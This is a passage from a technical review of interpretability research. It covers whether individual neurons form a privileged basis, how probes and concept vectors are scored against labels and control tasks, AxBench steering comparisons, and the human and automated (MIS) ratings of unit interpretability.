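$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha\theta & -\sin \alpha\theta \\ \sin \alpha\theta & \cos \alpha\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

so $\alpha = 0$ leaves the neuron basis as it is and $\alpha = 1$ gives the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ grew, and at $\alpha = 1$ it was 80% lower than for the units.

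*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365. Places365 is a related collection with fewer photographs but more scene categories. The number of detectors dropped for both networks, and it dropped further for the Places365 network, which had more to begin with.

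The drop does not come from any loss of information. Suppose a linear readout computes $w \cdot f(x)$ from the original activations. Because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix, the weights $Qw$ give exactly the same output from the rotated ones:

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qf(x)) = w^{\top} Q^{\top} Q f(x) = w \cdot f(x) .$$

The new weight vector is also the same length as the old one, so a penalty on the squared length of the weights doesn't favour either basis. The argument extends to the later layers. If they compute the function $g$, then $g'(r) = g(Q^{\top}r)$ gives the same outputs from $r = Qf(x)$.

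Zhou and colleagues also checked that ordinary training can find such a solution. They froze AlexNet up to the pooling step after the fifth layer and retrained the remaining layers from random weights. The original network's accuracy on Places365 was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% with the unrotated activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

In their pictures for the concept "head", the top images of the best rotated axis looked highly consistent, but the axis had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit. A direction can pick out a few excellent examples while overlapping poorly with the concept in the rest of the dataset. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who compared directions by eye and looked only at the strongest responses, reached a different result.

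### What the rotation test leaves open

The result shows that not every direction in this layer is as interpretable as a unit, at least for these concepts and this score. Bau and colleagues also say it is consistent with a stronger claim, that learning converges to a special basis in which individual units correspond to meaningful factors. A comparison with random bases is weak evidence for that claim, because units could score higher than random directions and still score far below the best axes.

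Suppose the concepts lie along directions that each combine two units equally, such as $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each unit is then 45 degrees from two concept directions, which is a cosine of 0.71. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with any given concept direction, and only about 0.2 with the closest one. The units would easily outscore random axes, but rotating each pair of units by 45 degrees would give an even better basis.

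The steady decline with $\alpha$ does not rule out a more interpretable basis either, because it only shows that interpretability falls along a path from the neuron basis towards a random one. A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 free parameters, so a random path is very unlikely to lead towards the few bases that might be more interpretable. Finding them requires a search, such as fitting directions to the concept labels or learning a dictionary from the activations.

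Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if the concept it matches is missing from Broden's fixed list, even if people would recognise the concept at once. Likewise, a rotated axis that responds to a visual pattern without a common English name counts as uninterpretable, so the 80% drop concerns named concepts and doesn't measure how coherent a viewer would find the images. Even for units, the label can differ from what people see. People described one unit as "horizontal lines", but the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk".

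Counting unique concepts can also show a larger drop after rotation than counting interpretable axes. For example, if 100 units detect 50 different concepts before rotation and 40 axes detect 10 concepts afterward, the number of unique concepts falls by 80%, while the number of interpretable axes falls by 60%. Rotation could plausibly cause this repetition because every rotated axis mixes all the units, so the same few dominant concepts may appear in many axes. Counting unique concepts is still useful because a layer with 100 grass detectors represents less variety than a layer with 100 different detectors.

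The number of unique detectors also depends on the number of axes. Zhou and colleagues widened the fifth layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and found many more unique detectors, although classification accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. The rotation test avoids this problem because both bases have 256 axes, but a dictionary with thousands of elements would have an advantage over the units.

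Training conditions also affect the alignment. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. It had far fewer detectors than the ordinary networks, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, but they did not test this. A result for one version of AlexNet may not hold for networks with other components.

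### Do separately trained networks share axes?

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a basis can be privileged. Its axes can line up with interpretable features, or they can recur in independently trained systems. Network Dissection measures only the first. Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in AlexNets trained from different random starting weights, but the detectors themselves could still differ between networks.

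Measurements of whether axes recur give a mixed picture. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different starting weights and looked for the one-to-one matching of units that made their activations most similar. If $X^1_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in one network and $p$ assigns it a partner in the other, the quantity is

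$$\max_{p} \sum_{i} \mathrm{Cov}\big(X^1_i,\, X^2_{p(i)}\big).$$

The matches were far from perfect and barely improved in networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. Training therefore did not lead these networks to a common set of units. But when Brown and colleagues gave both networks the same frozen early layers, the later layers matched substantially better. Sharing two blocks was enough to produce this improvement in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer.

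Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes across individual brains, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. De Varda and colleagues describe the test behind this work as comparing how well two systems' axes match before and after a random rotation of one system.

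These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Units in two networks can match one another better than rotated axes do and still match poorly in absolute terms. Brown and colleagues found that trained networks don't come close to having the same units. The rotation baseline tests only whether the units have more in common than arbitrary axes with the same geometry.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a network can work equally well in any basis. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and multiplied the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity by a random orthogonal matrix. They then froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell markedly, and rotating later layers reduced it more. When they rotated successive layers, accuracy fell by a similar amount to when they left the same layers untrained.

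This is compatible with the retraining result from Zhou and colleagues, where rotation caused a loss of only 0.2 percentage points, because the two studies applied the rotation at different places. Zhou and colleagues rotated activations after the nonlinearity, so the next layer's weights could undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the values before the nonlinearity. A ReLU then sets a different set of values to zero, and later layers cannot recover what it removes. The neuron basis therefore matters to how the network computes its activations, even though a linear readout of the finished activations works equally well in any basis.

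The nonlinearity also seems to determine which axes become special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes experiments with new activation functions that single out directions other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions rather than the neuron axes.

### Axes without a nonlinearity

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Every read and write passes through a linear map, and no nonlinearity acts on the vector's coordinates one at a time. As with word embeddings, one could therefore change the axes without changing what the model computes. The stream should then have no privileged basis, and a single coordinate should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

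In practice the coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, far outside the normal range. As a more general test they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For values $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

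$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[(z - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

which equals 3 for a normal distribution. If every feature lies along a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, with kurtosis close to 3. The measured values were far higher. After a random rotation of the same activations, they were almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. They also considered limited numerical precision, but rotating the trained model's stream hardly changed its loss, and models trained with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original. In those models,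 the kurtosis of the stream itself was about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations.

That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by running statistics for that weight, so its steps depend on the coordinate system. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves in proportion to the gradient, which gives equivalent results in any rotated system. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimiser. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a small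 model. It does not show that the outlying coordinates are interpretable, since a coordinate can take extreme values without tracking any recognisable concept.

De Varda and colleagues tested the content of the coordinates more directly, in 12 language models from six families. For each target, such as a unit in another model, they found the coordinate whose responses correlated best with it on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on held-out inputs. They repeated this after random rotations of the stream, and with a rotation they optimised to give the best matches. A coordinate's scale alone doesn't raise its correlation with a target. They also dropped the first token of every sentence, and any final punctuation mark or special token, because activations there were often so large that they inflated the results.

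The original coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27 with their matched units in other models, measured on 627 sentences, while randomly rotated coordinates had 0.25. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. It was about the same size whether the two models differed only in random seed or had different architectures.

The coordinates also matched linguistic features better than random axes did, including the grammaticality of sentences, the correct inflection of invented words, category membership, and ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight, sound or emotion. The average advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for grammaticality to 0.054 for the perceptual ratings, and it appeared in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the feature.

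The optimised rotation, which the AlexNet test lacked, beat the original coordinates in every model and on every target. For linguistic features and for other models' units, this gap was much larger than the gap between original and random axes. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did equally well, so the advantage did not depend on tailoring the axes to one feature at a time. De Varda and colleagues call the original coordinates "partially canonical". They report that, in work by Khosla and colleagues, the original axes of vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to the optimum. A unit's advantage over random directions therefore depends heavily on the type of network and layer.

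Most of the alignment appears during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia language models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five model sizes. Before training, the original coordinates matched across seeds 0.003 better than rotated ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. By the end of training, the difference had grown to 0.014, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens.

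Why coordinates recur across models remains unsettled. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints of a hard task can make privileged axes emerge. De Varda and colleagues point out that a formal argument of this kind, by Yamins and Nayebi, assumes a nonlinearity that acts on each unit, which the residual stream lacks. The neurons inside each layer do have such a nonlinearity, and De Varda and colleagues suggest that the stream may inherit its axes from them. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few of these neurons, perhaps because Adam scales each output weight separately, it could take on their tuning. They leave testing this explanation to future experiments.

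## Scoring directions fitted to labelled concepts

A probe is a direction that a researcher fits to one labelled concept, much as De Varda and colleagues fitted a whole rotation to labelled features. Fitting changes what a label-based score means. A unit's axis exists before anyone labels an image, so a close match between a unit and a concept is a finding about the network. A close match between a probe and its training labels may reflect only the fitting, because the probe's direction was chosen to reproduce those labels as well as possible. In a layer with 512 units, a linear classifier can reproduce almost any labelling of 100 images without error, including a random one.

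A probe is fitted to labels, so a label-based score for it has to come from held-out data. That score measures how well a linear classifier can read the concept out of the layer, not whether a person could tell what the direction responds to. A score based on the similarity of the examples that activate the direction most doesn't use the labels, so it is a separate test.

Picking the best of 256 units for a concept also uses the labels, but it leaves far less room for overfitting than fitting 256 free weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an SAE test called sparse probing, which lies between the two. It picks the $k$ latents most informative about a label, trains a classifier on those alone and reports the test accuracy for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5.

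*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) is unusually careful in separating the steps. It splits a million simulated detector events into five disjoint sets: 75% for training the SAE, 10% for checking its reconstructions, 7% for finding latents that match a physical concept, 6% for testing those matches and 2% for interventions. Removing or overwriting the latents that passed the tests left the model's main output, the direction of the neutrino, essentially unchanged, so a concept can be readable on held-out data even if the network hardly uses it for its task.

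### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a combination of filters (channels) captures a concept than the best single filter does. They used Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection, and mainly studied AlexNet, with activations taken after the ReLU. Their first task was segmentation, for the 682 concepts that have pixel labels. As in Network Dissection, they reduced each filter's activation map $A_k(x)$ to an on/off map by keeping the positions above a threshold $T_k$. They then learned one weight per filter to predict the labelled region:

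$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the sum to a value between zero and one, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if the result exceeds one half. The second task was to decide whether an image contains a concept at all, for 1,189 concepts. Here the weights apply to each filter's average over positions, $\bar{A}_k(x)$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\, \bar{A}_k(x)\Big).$$

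Only the second set of weights is a direction in activation space in the usual sense, because the segmentation weights combine on/off maps that don't record how strongly each filter responds.

Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one part of the images and scored them on another. For segmentation, they also chose the best single filter on the training part, which Network Dissection had not done. On held-out images, the combination did at least as well as the single filter for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, and this share fell steadily to 75.7% in the fifth. For classification, the share was between 85.0% and 90.2% in every layer. Combinations beat single filters by up to four times on colours. Across several networks, the improvement was two- to fourfold for those trained on labels and five- to sixfold for those trained without them. This suggests that networks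 trained without labels spread concepts over more filters.

The classification comparison may overstate the advantage of combinations over single filters. Its "single filter" is the one with the largest absolute weight in the full combination, refitted alone. When filters are correlated, a different filter might be more accurate on its own.

Overfitting was usually the cause when the combination did worse than a single unit. Of the 133 classification failures in the fifth layer, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images. In segmentation, some failures also came from objects that covered less than 1% of the image. A unit has no weights to fit, so a comparison on rare concepts favours units for reasons unrelated to how the network represents the concept.

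For most categories, classification accuracy stopped improving at about 50 of the fifth layer's 256 filters, and for scenes at about 15. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Fong and Vedaldi compute the segmentation score only over images that contain the concept. A combination of filters isn't penalized for also activating on images without the concept, so it can score high even when its top examples from the whole dataset show something else. The score also obscures how often single filters miss the concept. On many images of a dog or a train, the best filter never reached its threshold and marked nothing. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from each decile of the score distribution instead of only the best ones.

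### Concept activation vectors

Thirty images of a concept, set against random images, can be enough to train a concept activation vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* uses the vector to ask whether a concept influences the network's output for some class. If $h_k$ computes the score of class $k$ from the layer's activations $f(x)$, and $v$ is the vector at length one, the sensitivity of the class to the concept at image $x$ is

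$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

A positive $S(x)$ means that a small step along $v$ raises the class score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, the method trains the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. It then uses a two-sided $t$-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction raises the class score as often as it lowers it. The method divides the significance level by two to correct for multiple tests.

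With 500 runs, the test is very sensitive. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.013, and an average of 0.54 is significant. The runs also share the same concept images, so an accidental feature of those images can shift all 500 scores the same way. The test measures a vector's effect on a class score, so a vector can pass it without having coherent top examples.

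The same paper informally checks the examples by sorting images of one class by the cosine between their activations and the vector for a concept, using images not used in training. Among pictures of stripes, the three closest to the vector for "CEO" were pinstripes. Among pictures of neckties, the three closest to the vector for "model women" all showed women wearing neckties. Both sets are coherent, but the first shows a fabric associated with CEOs rather than CEOs themselves.

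### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy still leaves open how much of the work the probe does. A flexible classifier with plenty of data can learn a task from any representation that preserves the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels for comparison. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, from the word vectors of the early language model ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

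$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point gain on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that it found structure the linear probe missed. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, and restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

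Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than probes on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps probes on both the linguistic task and the control task.

One difficulty with selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the representation may contribute to the control task even though the labels are random. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared,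 but other experiments in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

A control works best when it targets a shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher response than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

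### AxBench

The broadest comparison of labelled directions with learned dictionaries, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), uses language models. It tests how well each method detects a concept in text and steers a model towards that concept. The activations come from the residual stream of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31).

For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from a public list of machine-written descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept had 144 training texts. Half were responses in which GPT-4o-mini had worked the concept into an answer, and half were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. They used about 72 more texts per concept for evaluation, including hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept "river bank", a hard negative could be a text about a savings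 bank.

The methods differ in what they do with the labels:

- Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of the negative texts from that of the positive ones.
- The probe is a linear classifier trained on individual tokens.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one vector for detection and steering together.
- The plain SAE method uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, with its encoder for detection and its decoder for steering.
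- SAE-A instead picks the latent with the highest AUROC on the training texts.
- PCA takes the first principal component of the positive texts.
- Prompting asks a language model whether the concept is present or, for steering, adds an instruction to use it.
- The bag-of-words classifier counts words in the text and never looks at the model's activations.

Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answered ten instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over the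 four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three detectors do not differ significantly, and the plain SAE latents score far lower. Using labels to choose the latent closes about nine tenths of that gap. The dictionaries mostly contained a suitable latent, but it was badly described or the written descriptions led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions favour individual words over more abstract ideas.

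The bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, comes within 0.03 of the best directions, so a high detection AUROC here need not reflect anything the model has computed beyond the words in the text. A fitted direction can also pick up a difference in style along with the concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training texts and Gemma wrote all the negative ones. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, so they somewhat lower the scores of directions that respond to its style.

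The probe's weights separated the texts as well as difference-in-means did, but steered less than half as well when added to the activations. This fits the distinction between a filter and a pattern, since the difference in means is proportional to the pattern. SAE-A likewise detected concepts much better than the plain SAE method but steered slightly worse.

### Replies and later results

The replies to AxBench concern steering and do not address its detection results. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that track the input from latents that affect the output. Their input score is the share of a latent's most activating words that are also among the 20 words its decoder direction promotes most. Their output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes those words in the model's next prediction. Few latents scored high on both.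 One latent responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but steering with it had no effect until the strength was so high that the model kept repeating "school".

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 at those layers in AxBench. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, because its averages cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the AxBench figures cover all of them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that choosing latents by their effect on the model's predictions improved steering in all three models it tested.

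In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) again used labels, matching latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but stayed below prompting. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score to the selection helped only modestly. SAE-A steered poorly, but it had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop concepts without a good latent. Prompting is also well ahead in *MAxBench* (2026), scoring 1.77 on the AxBench measure, against 0.67 for SAE latents and 0.29 for isotropic directions, which have no preferred orientation.

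### Why an accurate probe can have confusing top examples

Top examples come from the extreme end of a large dataset, where even an accurate probe can rank many images without the concept highly. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.94, and its responses to images with and without the concept are normally distributed with equal spread, so the two averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. If 1,000 images in a million show the concept, only about 73 of the 200 highest-ranked images will show it. AxBench has a milder version of this problem. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that about 1% of the texts were positive, the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) at layer 10 of the smaller model fell from 0.91 to 0.68.

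Correlated concepts are a second cause. Fong and Vedaldi found a cosine of 0.90 between their classification vectors for "bedroom" and "headboard", and 0.85 for "bedroom" and "bed", so the top images for "bedroom" may be close-ups of beds. A concept's vector also depends on the task used to fit it. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" for segmentation, but "muzzle" and "paw" for classification. Two probes with the same label can therefore have quite different top examples.

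Training also does little to order the top-ranked images, because positive images with large responses add almost nothing to the loss. With the usual logistic loss, a positive image with a response of 5 contributes about 0.007, and one with a response of 10 about 0.00005. Because the response is linear, it keeps growing for inputs far from the training set, so unusual images with large activations can outrank typical ones.

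Finally, many weight vectors can fit the labels equally well. With 60 training images in a layer of 512 units, the vectors orthogonal to all 60 activation vectors form a space of at least 452 dimensions. Adding any of them to the probe's weights leaves every training response unchanged. A penalty on the length of the weights rules out these additions, but probes can still agree on nearly all held-out images and differ on a few unusual ones. If one probe responds like another to ordinary images but much more strongly to a dozen screenshots, the screenshots become its top examples, even though the two probes have nearly the same accuracy.

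### What a score without labels would add

A high MIS for a probe would show that the images that activate it most strongly resemble one another, which held-out accuracy does not establish. But the resemblance might come from something other than the labelled concept, as with the pinstripes, so someone would still have to check whether the images show the concept.

The two tests are also partly dependent. People choose concepts such as "dog" because their instances look alike, so a probe that reliably retrieves dogs will tend to score well on image similarity. The result would be more informative for concepts without a fixed appearance, although a low score for those might reflect the limits of the MIS's similarity model.

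A direction's top examples can look similar even if the direction doesn't matter across the whole dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied sentences that strongly activate directions in a language model. When annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the space. The pattern came mainly from one small neighbourhood at the end of the direction. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a related problem in the image classifier ResNet-50. Out of 50,000 images, the 15 that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on the output. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. They tested only neurons, but a probe also responds to a whole range of inputs.

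No study appears to have applied the MIS, or a comparable score that needs no labels, to probe directions. The image sorting in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* serves a similar purpose, but a reader judges the rows by eye. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a suitable score, but applies it to neurons and SAE latents. This score measures the similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the unit. Fong and Vedaldi's classification weights would be a convenient starting point because they already act on channel averages, cover more than a thousand concepts, and each come with a single filter for comparison.

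## Automated scores from example images

Scores that compare images without using labels developed from a human task that Borowski and colleagues devised in 2021 to measure how well example images help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants study a unit's reference images, then pick which of two new images activates the unit more strongly. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Participants don't have to describe the unit's function in words, so the task also works for visual patterns without a name, which the fixed concept list of Network Dissection would miss.

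### Human ratings of units

Zimmermann and colleagues used this task in their 2023 study of nine vision models, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For each model they drew 84 units at random, choosing the layer first so that the wide later layers would not dominate the sample. Crowd workers had to pass practice trials, and the main task included a few obvious trials to check that they were paying attention. About 30 people rated each unit. The published dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

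When the reference images were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Synthetic images optimised to activate the unit helped them less. The newest models did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

These figures come from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images are among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images and drew the new images from less extreme positions, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at that first step, and a unit's score on the easy task was a poor predictor of the size of its drop. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which is evidence against the explanation that a unit behaves differently in a small cluster of extreme images. A high score on the usual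 task therefore shows that people can recognise the images that activate a unit most and least, but they may understand much less about its response to the images in between.

The study assumed that features lie along the unit axes. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that above-chance accuracy makes this assumption reasonable but does not rule out other arrangements. All the human ratings in the dataset are of units.

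Participants can also find the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show ears of corn and one of the new images does too, the other must be correct, and participants don't need to know what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they reached 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the original ratings, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Relative to these new baselines, the transformer scores higher, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

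Elimination is easier when the bottom images are recognisable, so two-ended directions may have a higher baseline than neurons recorded after a ReLU.

### From the task to a formula

The MIS measures image similarity with DreamSim, which passes two images through several pretrained vision networks and computes the cosine between the resulting vectors. The networks were fine-tuned on human judgements of which images look alike.

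For each trial, the MIS uses these similarities to compute the quantity $D$ defined earlier. The first bracket in $D$, $\Delta_+$, measures how much more $q^+$, the new image from the top of the ranking, resembles the top references than the bottom ones, on average. The second, $\Delta_-$, measures the same for $q^-$, the new image from the bottom, so $D = \Delta_+ - \Delta_-$. Taking differences twice removes two kinds of bias. If $q^+$ is a cluttered picture that resembles everything a little, the extra similarity cancels within $\Delta_+$. If the top references resemble everything, the extra similarity appears in both $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

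The next step converts $D$ into a probability of answering correctly, and the last averages the probability over $N = 20$ trials:

$$p = \sigma(\alpha D), \qquad \mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i ,$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the simulated participant is. Zimmermann and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.16$ to match the range of the human scores, using 5% of the rated units.

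The following similarities for one trial are invented:

| New image | Average similarity to top references | Average similarity to bottom references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q^+$ | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| $q^-$ | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

Here $D = 0.31 - (-0.05) = 0.36$. The formula then gives $\sigma(0.16 \times 0.36) = 0.51$, barely better than guessing, although the images clearly match their references. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $D$ cannot exceed 4, and the formula as printed cannot give a score above $\sigma(0.16 \times 4) = 0.65$. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues report groups of units with an average MIS of 0.99. The same multiplication appears in an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024).

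Their code most likely divides by 0.16, although it might instead use similarities on a larger scale. Dividing gives $\sigma(0.36/0.16) = \sigma(2.25) = 0.90$ for this trial, which fits the published scores, so the calculations below also divide by 0.16. Anyone who computes the MIS for new directions needs to settle this first, because the choice changes every score.

The sigmoid also gives higher scores to directions whose $D$ is consistent across trials. A direction with $D = 0.36$ in all 20 trials scores 0.90. One with $D = 0.72$ in ten trials and zero in the other ten has the same average $D$ but scores 0.74.

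The same increase in $D$ raises the probability less near the top of the scale. Raising $D$ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the probability from 0.78 to 0.92, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds less than 0.02. In layers where the units already score well, a set of directions could have much more coherent examples than the units and still show only a small gain in MIS.

The formula has the same elimination problem as the human task, because similar bottom examples are enough to raise $D$. If they alone give $D = 0.4$, the probability is 0.92, even when the top examples are random. Repeating Colin and colleagues' control would take little compute here, since it only requires recalculating the score with references from the middle of the ranking.

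### Agreement with people

The correlation of 0.80 between the MIS and the human scores is close to the highest one could expect, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and is therefore uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the effect of this noise by simulating 30 random answers for each unit, with the unit's observed accuracy as the probability of a correct answer. They concluded that the noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82. When scores were averaged over whole models, the correlation between the MIS and the human scores was 0.98.

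The choice of similarity measure matters a lot for individual units. Replacing DreamSim with the older measures DISTS and LPIPS lowered the correlation to about 0.70 and 0.50 respectively, although all three did about equally well on model averages. Good agreement on averages therefore doesn't show that a score can rank single units, let alone single directions.

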